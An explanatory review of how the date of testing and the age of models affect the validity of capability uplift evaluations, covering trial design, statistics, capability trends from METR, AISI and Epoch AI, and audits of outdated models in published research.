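# Research vintage and the validity of capability uplift evaluations for language models

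## What is an uplift evaluation, and which dates does it carry?

An uplift evaluation is an experiment that measures a language model's uplift, which is how much the model improves what people can do. Researchers give one group access to the model, withhold it from another, and compare how the two groups perform on the same task. AI companies run these studies on their most capable systems, called frontier models, and governments also commission them, often to learn whether a model would help somebody do serious harm.

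The word "uplift" implies improvement, but a model can leave people no better off or slow them down. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, therefore prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study based on interviews with 16 people who have run uplift studies, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" a misnomer but keep it because it is the established term in AI policy.

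### Why researchers use a control arm

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that the model answers on its own. Benchmarks are cheaper than uplift studies because developers can run the same benchmark again on every new release, while an uplift study needs a new group of people each time.

A benchmark score doesn't measure how much a model helps a person. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about a laboratory technique. A beginner who asks it the wrong question, or can't tell which answers are wrong, may gain very little from it. If a search engine would have led the beginner to the same answers, the gain is zero. Conversely, a model with a middling score might help a great deal if it catches the one mistake that stops most beginners. Paskov and colleagues conclude that benchmarks alone are poor predictors of a model's real-world effects.

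Participants in the control arm work without the model, usually with internet access only, and their results show what people could have managed anyway. The measured uplift therefore depends on what the control arm may use. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of coding assistants. Programmers already had editors that completed their code, so the assistant's measured benefit depends on which of those older tools the control group keeps.

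"Internet only" is also ambiguous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that search engines now build AI into their results and that AI writes a growing share of web pages. People in the control arm may therefore get help from a model without opening a chatbot. Some evaluators try to prevent this by limiting the control arm to what was online in 2023. The control arm thus has its own date, and two studies of the same model can disagree because their control arms used versions of the internet from different dates.

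### What the studies test, and how

Most of the safety interest is in three dangerous capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and automated AI research, in which models take over or speed up the work of building better models. The usual worry about weapons is that a model could help a beginner through steps that used to require training. For automated AI research, the closest uplift studies measure how much faster programmers work with a model's help. Biology was the most common subject among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, accounting for six of the 16.

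Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set substitute tasks, such as producing a harmless agent by similar methods. The designs differ in how closely these tasks resemble making a weapon.

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the model. This matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled, and their advantage could be mistaken for the model's effect. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* describes an early trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned the people in each group to work with the internet alone or with the internet and GPT-4. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial on hacking, in which 157 participants attempted security challenges, half of them with AI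 tools. Other trials take place in a wet lab, where participants do hands-on work with real samples. These trials are slow and expensive, and many are very small. Two of the wet-lab studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had eight and ten participants.

In an expert-graded planning exercise, participants write a plan for an attack and specialists judge whether it would work. The same table includes an exercise in which 15 small teams played the attackers, some with a language model and the web and others with the web alone. Such exercises can cover a whole plot, which a laboratory task rarely can. However, a plan doesn't show whether its writer could carry it out, and many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted found paper-based tasks highly dubious as proxies for real threats.

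Researchers can also have people answer a set of questions, often an existing benchmark, with and without a model. This in silico (computer-based) work yields many scored answers per person, which makes small differences easier to see, but it doesn't measure hands-on skill. Studies that use planning exercises or question sets can also assign people at random, so the type of task doesn't determine the quality of the comparison.

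### Reading the numbers

In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each arm, 10 people complete the task with the model (20%) and 5 complete it in the control arm (10%). The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, 20% / 10% = 2.0. A risk ratio of 1 would mean the model had no effect, and one below 1 would mean people did worse with it. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually bad, but here "risk" means the chance of success.

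Five extra successes could easily be luck. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and researchers build it by a method that would capture the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. A standard approximation works on the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(2.0) ± 1.96 × √(1/10 − 1/50 + 1/5 − 1/50)

Converting back gives an interval from 0.74 to 5.4. The data are compatible with the language model cutting the success rate by about a quarter or multiplying it by about five. Because the interval includes 1, the result is null, meaning not statistically significant. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the ratio would still be 2.0, but the interval would run from 1.46 to 2.74 and the result would be significant.

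A null result does not prove that the model has no effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists three possible explanations: there may be no effect, the study may have been too small to detect a real effect, or the data may be ambiguous. The second explanation is plausible in the invented trial, because if the model truly doubled success from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would reach significance only about three times in ten.

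The P value is easy to misread in a similar way. It is the probability of getting data at least this far from "no effect" if there were no effect, and in the example it is about 0.17. That does not mean there is a 17% chance that the model is useless, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* rejects that reading outright. Even *There was no difference (p = 0.079)*, a short piece that rightly warns against treating non-significance as equivalence, makes this error when it describes its own P value as the probability that the observed difference is a false positive.

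Researchers disagree about how strictly to test for statistical significance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new claims, a tenth of the customary 0.05. This reduces false alarms, but more studies will produce null results unless they recruit far more people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of a pilot study, proposes replacing formal hypothesis testing in uplift studies with close description of how people use the system. The strict threshold seems the worse fit for small trials when the concern is missing a danger. The effect size and its interval, which the guidelines also call for, are more informative than the label "significant".

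### The dates in order

A study that tests a publicly available model has five dates, in this order: when the developer releases the model, when the experiments start, when they end, when the researchers publish, and when a reader relies on the report.

| Event | Date | Days since model release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model | 1 March 2025 | 0 |
| Experiments start | 1 June 2025 | 92 |
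| Experiments end | 31 July 2025 | 152 |
| Researchers publish | 1 February 2026 | 337 |
| Reader relies on the report | 1 October 2026 | 579 |

Model age is the time from the release of the newest model in the study to publication, here 337 days. Publication lag is the time from the end of the experiments to publication, here 337 − 152 = 185 days. Faster writing and review could shorten the lag, but model age would have been 152 days even if the study had been published on the last day of the experiments. Neither measure includes the 242 days between publication and when the reader picks up the report.

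Temporal lag, a term from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), differs from both measures. It compares the release date of the tested model with that of the best model available at the time of testing. If a rival had released a stronger model on 1 May 2025, the invented study would have had a temporal lag of 61 days when its experiments began. A team can avoid this lag by picking the newest model on the first day, but its results will still age afterwards.

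When a company tests its own model before launch, it finishes the experiments before the release date. It may publish the results on launch day in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, in which case the model age is zero. The reader's delay still applies, and the company may have released a different version from the one it tested.

A study's vintage consists of the dates of its experiments and the release dates of the models used. Readers need both because other things change besides the models.

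### Which conclusions the dates put in doubt

Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference between the arms. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot threaten internal validity, and so do weaker participants who drop out of one arm more than the other. External validity concerns whether the result holds for other users, tasks and models, and at other times.

Vintage mainly affects external validity. If the invented trial was fair in the summer of 2025, it remains a fair measurement of that model with those people, but after later releases the result may no longer apply to anything people use. Paskov and colleagues describe an uplift result as a point-in-time effect of one model, for one population, on one task. Their interviewees stressed that users change too. People learn to work with language models, so the same group could perform differently six months later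 even with the same model.

Time can affect internal validity only when the model changes during the study. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing far more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such an update reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm receive different treatments, which makes the comparison less valid. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison may still be valid, but the trial then measures a changing product over several weeks rather than a single model.

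The wider problem is familiar in social science, where Munger's *Knowledge Decays* uses "temporal validity" for the form of external validity in which the setting of interest lies in the future. Munger argues that findings about a fast-changing world lose their value as that world changes, and that an analyst who refuses to make strong assumptions cannot apply a finding to a later setting at all. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to him, suggests that this may be too pessimistic for research in practice. Much depends on which assumptions one is willing to make. For uplift, an obvious assumption is that a newer model helps people at least as much as the older one did. That is often plausible, but the old trial did not test it.

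The word "AI" can obscure which system a study tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with its simplest settings and no web search. The abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, a headline reports that AI does, and a doctor who reads either can't tell which system failed. In biology, the word covers even more kinds of system. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who say "AI" usually mean chatbots, which are different from specialised biological design tools that can predict protein structures or design new proteins. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account of a large laboratory trial, avoids part of the problem by calling its result a snapshot of mid-2025 capabilities.

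*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template for stating a result without overclaiming. Filled in for the invented trial, with the model's name and version added, it would read roughly like this: among beginners attempting this task in June and July 2025, access to this version of this model alongside the internet multiplied the success rate by 2.0 (95% interval 0.74 to 5.4), compared with the internet alone. The template ends with the caveat that any generalisation beyond that scope requires additional evidence.

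## How fast do the relevant capabilities change?

The invented trial tested a model that was 337 days old when the results appeared. How much this matters depends on how far models advance in that time, which varies by measure. The broadest measures show fast and fairly steady progress, but in particular fields the pace ranges from a doubling every few months to one every year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

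A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models eventually answer nearly everything on it correctly and their scores stop reflecting further improvement. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, reports in *Interpreting ECI* that benchmarks reach this point, called saturation, in one to three years. It therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

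The method relies on models that have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose an older model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. The difference shows how much harder the second benchmark is. Epoch AI can then compare a new model that took only the hard benchmark with a very old one that took only the easy one. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which in its basic form is:

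expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability takes models from failing most questions to answering most correctly, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

A gap of about three ECI points can go with a large difference in scores on a hard test. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano at its high setting has an ECI of 138.8 and solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of 142.0 and solved 19%, more than twice as many. On a test that is easy for both models, the same gap would barely affect the scores.

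Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its later page on GPT-6 Astra give the scores of successive leading models on its capabilities index: 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Epoch AI first estimated that scores had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later estimate, covering the period since late 2024, is 14 points a year. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

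Progress inside the companies may be faster than public scores suggest. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as summarised by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research. If that is right, the pace will probably keep changing, and a fixed rate of 14 points a year will understate later progress.

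The evidence for this is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. Researchers outside the companies mostly test public models, so the figure of 14 to 16 points a year suits their studies better.

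### Time horizons

METR also measures capability in human working time. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to attempt most of its hundred-odd software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability.

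A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, and somebody who already knows the code would usually be quicker.

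METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used a larger set of tasks, and the accompanying table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, read the same release as tenfold growth per year, which would mean a doubling about every 110 days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. Including Claude Mythos Preview, then the newest model, shortens this to 4 months, according to AISI's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

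These estimates measure slightly different things. The seven-month figure covers models since 2019, while the 89-day figure covers only those since 2024. AISI used the 80% horizon and started with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure. About four months seems the better working estimate, since it uses later data and hardly depends on whether one counts the newest model.

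METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains why estimates below 16 hours can be unreliable too. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR more often has to guess how long people would need for them. The best models also complete most of the suite, which leaves few failures to show where their limit is. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time.

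The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow, but such an error would shift old and new models together and not change the slope. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope.

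METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment.

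### Cyber attack

Software horizons are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. AISI applies the same method to hacking, with tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The one result AISI gives in full is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

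In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May 2026 AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

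AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) so it can compare models over time. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The series therefore understates what the newest models can do, and it can't show by how much.

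For harder tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into. A later version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. This complicates the idea of model age, because a study may give the right model name and release date but describe a weaker version than the one its readers have.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a better defended range with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. Five months is slightly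 longer than the doubling time AISI had estimated in February.

The newer model also needed well under half the time and money. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A result that records only success or failure would not show this difference.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

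### Biology

AISI has not published a comparable doubling time for biology. Its evidence comes mostly from comparing models' test scores with those of specialists. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, and frontier models have far surpassed that. AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and work out why an experiment failed. It reports considerable progress on both over two years of testing. By December 2025 it considered major models reliable at writing protocols for building viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

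Troubleshooting matters because people usually learn it through practice. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, measures it with 322 difficult questions about failed or uncertain virology experiments. The experts who took the test answered only questions within their own specialities and could use the internet.

| Who answered | When | Score |
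|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| Latest models | May 2026 | 55% to 61% |

The first two scores come from *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, which also reports that o3 did better than 94% of the experts on the questions in their own fields. Hindustan Times reports the third score and describes it as level with teams of the best human virologists.

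*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) covers an earlier period, testing 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the virology questions without images rose more than fourfold in that time. No later model can repeat that gain on the full test, because a perfect score would be only 2.3 times o3's. The rise from 44% to about 60% can't show whether models are improving more slowly at virology than at software, where the time horizon doubles every four months, because only the percentage score has an upper limit.

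SecureBio's own tests suggest that question sets are becoming less informative. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded all the expert scores on the fixed-question tests. It also performed strongly on tasks that required it to act in several steps, but those results were less conclusive. The multi-step tasks are closer to what a laboratory assistant does, and they would still show differences between new models.

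### What a delay amounts to

A delay of 12 months corresponds to 14 to 15 ECI points at Epoch AI's pace and about 16 at OpenAI's. The reader of the invented trial picked it up 579 days after the tested model's release. At Epoch AI's pace, the model would by then be 22 to 24 points behind the frontier, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It would be further behind if it was not the best model available when it came out.

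Time horizons grow by multiplication instead. If the horizon doubles every d months, after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles three times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 8. The table applies this formula to each published doubling time.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 579 days |
|---|---|---|---|
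| METR, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3× | 6.6× |
| METR, January 2026 table | 89 days | 17× | 91× |
| METR, 80% horizon, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2× | 23× |
| AISI cyber, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8× | 5.2× |
| AISI cyber, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9× | 17× |

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in estimated growth over a long delay. METR's 89 days and AISI's 4.2 months differ by less than six weeks, yet over 579 days METR's figure implies four times as much growth as AISI's. Anyone who converts a delay into growth should therefore give a range. For a one-year delay, a range of three to eight times covers most of the estimates, but the 89-day doubling time implies growth far above that.

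AISI's own series shows how such a conversion can fail, even when the trend describes past results fairly well. Extrapolating from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in autumn 2025 with the 4.7-month doubling time would have predicted a horizon of roughly 50 minutes by May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview was completing every task of eight hours or more. A single model is a rough starting point, and six long tasks are a small sample, but neither easily explains an error this large.

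### Where the conversion breaks down

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that scores can't measure the distance between models. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a small step in any measure of AI capability might be a huge step in ability, or the reverse. On this view, 14 ECI points gained in 2024 need not equal 14 points gained in 2026. Lewis does accept that scores put models in roughly the right order. Someone with an old uplift study can therefore be much more confident that current models are more capable than the tested one than about how much more capable they are.

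A single score also hides differences between skills. In the example given in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most humans do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can reproduce both facts, so the post uses four indices instead of one. Epoch AI itself publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, but not for laboratory biology, where an uplift researcher would most want one.

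Performance on real work seems to lag behind performance on benchmarks, although the evidence is mixed. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. This doesn't contradict METR's trend.

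Progress looks less impressive at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Another possible reason for the gap is that staff changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, a complication that OpenAI acknowledges, according to iXBT's report. If people pass on harder work, success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

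Results also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

The slowest series measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on questions from 43 benchmarks and required immediate answers. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would double during a 12-month delay, compared with a roughly sevenfold increase on METR's software tasks. Most users let models reason first, so this series is a poor guide to uplift, but it shows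 how much the pace depends on test conditions.

Nobody has found a formula that converts a gain on these measures into uplift, meaning a gain in what people achieve with the model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with help from language models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Much of the models' knowledge evidently did not make it into the novices' answers.

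A more capable model might even be harder to use. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its new models pleasant to work with. Beginners would probably cope with these problems less well than experts, so a release that raises the ECI by several points could help experts a good deal and beginners hardly at all.

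## How old are the models in published evaluations?

Three audits from 2026 help show whether the invented trial's model age of 337 days is typical. They cover language model evaluations in general, many of them in medicine, and each audit measures age differently.

### Distance from the frontier

In the largest audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and the start of April 2026. They kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They used a DeepSeek language model to record which models each paper tested, based on its title and abstract, and two people coded 231 papers by hand as a check.

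They mainly measure how far the tested models lag in capability rather than in time. For each paper, they subtracted the highest ECI score among the tested models from the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The gap varies widely between papers. About 17% tested the best model available and so had no gap. In nearly a thousand papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, and the median gap was 29.35 points. Some of these papers may be less outdated than they look, because only about a fifth of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others say just "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor count as GPT-3.5 even though ChatGPT later used newer models. Interpreting "ChatGPT" according to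 each paper's date lowers the overall median only slightly, to 9.01.

Most papers don't report when the model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

A wrong guess about the test date can change the gap a lot. For a paper published on 1 March 2026 with no stated test date, the rule assumes testing took place on 2 September 2025, when the best model was GPT-5, with an ECI of 150. If the team had actually tested in January 2025, the best model would have been o1, at 142.3, and the rule would overstate the gap by 7.7 points.

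In the 746 papers that state their test date and used a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. There are two plausible reasons for the difference. The assumed 180 days may be too short. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 365 days instead, the median for the whole sample fell to 3.83, close to the figure for the dated papers. Alternatively, papers that give a date may differ from the rest. In medicine 28% of papers gave one, against 5% in coding, and papers that mainly tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had roughly three to five times the odds of giving one as papers on other developers' models. Teams that record dates may also be more careful about which model they use.

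These figures can't separate the two reasons. Researchers could do so by hiding the dates of the 746 papers, applying the 180-day rule, and seeing how far the median moved. Until somebody does this, it seems safest to say that the typical paper was somewhere between about 3 and 10 points behind the frontier when its authors ran the tests.

The gap on the day of publication is easier to determine because publication dates are known. Gringras and Salahshoor also calculated the gap with a delay of zero days, which compares each model with the best one available when the paper came out (except in the few papers that state a test date). The median gap was 14.84 points, or about a year of progress at the pace Epoch AI gives.

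The gap is also growing, by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. The models in published papers must therefore have improved by roughly 8.4 points a year, about two-thirds of the frontier's pace, as researchers switched to better ones.

The median gap was positive and growing under every assumed delay and on two other capability scales. However, Gringras and Salahshoor admit that a positive gap is close to a tautology, since the frontier is by definition the best model available, so a tested model can hardly be ahead of it. They also estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. The papers it missed seem to have used slightly older models, so a complete search would probably not shrink the gap.

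### Cheaper models and unreported settings

A paper can be behind the frontier even if the model it tests is new. Suppose a team tests GPT-4o mini in 2026. The evaluation has temporal lag because newer models have overtaken the whole GPT-4o family. It also has what Gringras and Salahshoor call tier lag, because the team chose the small version when the full GPT-4o was available. Tier lag would have been present the day GPT-4o mini launched, so publishing faster would not reduce it.

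Tier lag is counted only when a stronger model from the same family was available at the time of the test and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. This was the case for 4,014 papers, with a median difference of 12.63 points. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54. The difference is also always positive, because papers with no stronger model to compare are left out. The median therefore describes how much those teams gave up by using the weaker model, but doesn't measure how common that choice is.

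Many recent models can search the web, run code or reason at length before answering, and a test with these features switched off may understate what the model can do. Among papers with full text that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Among those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether it had access to them. Only 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model, although that share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

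Nobody can convert an unreported setting into ECI points, because the team may have used the best configuration without mentioning it. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much settings could matter. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools, to reach 9.9%. Three steps rest on measured scores, but each of those also swaps in an older model, and the other six are interpolated from related tests. They also multiply the nine factors as if they were independent, which they admit is a simplification. The example makes it plausible that settings matter a great deal, but the 9.9% isn't a measured result and shouldn't be quoted as one.

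### Conclusions about "AI"

Readers could allow for all this if abstracts specified what the researchers tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models studied. They adjusted this figure up from about 42% because the DeepSeek model had missed about a quarter of the general conclusions that the human coders found. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

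The 52.5% includes papers with some basis for a general claim about language models, such as one that finds the same failure in a dozen leading models, as well as papers that test one small model and have no such basis. A stricter count includes only papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning that tested models at least 12 points behind the frontier, fell short in setting up the model or reporting its settings, and made a general claim without any human comparison. By this count, 8.9% of papers had all of these problems.

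### The lag in medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the gap in time rather than capability. They collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and used fixed search patterns to find the names of 53 model families in titles and abstracts. For each record, they counted the quarters from the release of the newest model named to the record's publication. They could calculate this lag for 5,775 records. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

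Part of that rise would have happened whatever researchers did. ChatGPT was new in early 2023, so no study at that time could have tested an old version of it. Once a developer stops updating a model family, it gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore asked how much the lag would have grown if researchers had kept using the same mix of families as in 2023.

The calculation works like this. The mean lag in any quarter is the sum, over all families, of each family's share of the records multiplied by the average lag of the records that use it:

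mean lag = Σ (family's share × family's average lag)

They fixed the shares at their 2023 values and let only the lags change. For example, if half of the 2023 papers used a family that was then abandoned and the other half used a family with a new release every quarter, the abandoned family's lag would rise by one quarter per quarter while the updated family's lag stayed flat. With the shares fixed, the overall mean lag would rise by half a quarter per quarter.

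With the real data, the fixed-share lag rose by 0.753 quarters per quarter and would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The actual lag rose by 0.329. The share of the expected ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer families is:

1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 0.56

So the switch to newer models offset about 56% of the drift (95% interval 50% to 65%), where 100% would have kept the lag constant. The result depends somewhat on the baseline, and using only the first quarter of 2023 gives 65%.

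If the lag in medical research grows by 0.329 quarters every quarter, the release date of the typical tested model moves forward by only 0.671 quarters, or about two-thirds of the time that passes. Gringras and Salahshoor's figures imply the same fraction for capability. Such a close match must be partly luck, because the two audits use different scales, but both show a problem of roughly the same size.

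Two coding choices by Bin Tareaf and colleagues probably inflate the lag. First, they treat "ChatGPT" with no version given as GPT-3.5, whose last release in their table dates from early 2023. A 2026 paper that tested GPT-5 through ChatGPT, but said only "ChatGPT" in its abstract, would count as three years behind. This may matter a lot, because 2,070 records fall under GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, with a median lag of eight quarters. Second, their release table stops at the end of 2025, so models released in 2026 look older than they are. The ChatGPT rule doesn't explain all of the growth in the lag, because the lag still grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter among the 3,468 records that name a model family with releases in 2024 or later.

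Another choice has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. The main estimate treats a study whose abstract says "GPT-4" as having used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, but the team may have used the original. Assuming the earliest release instead gives growth of 0.673 quarters per quarter, about twice the main estimate.

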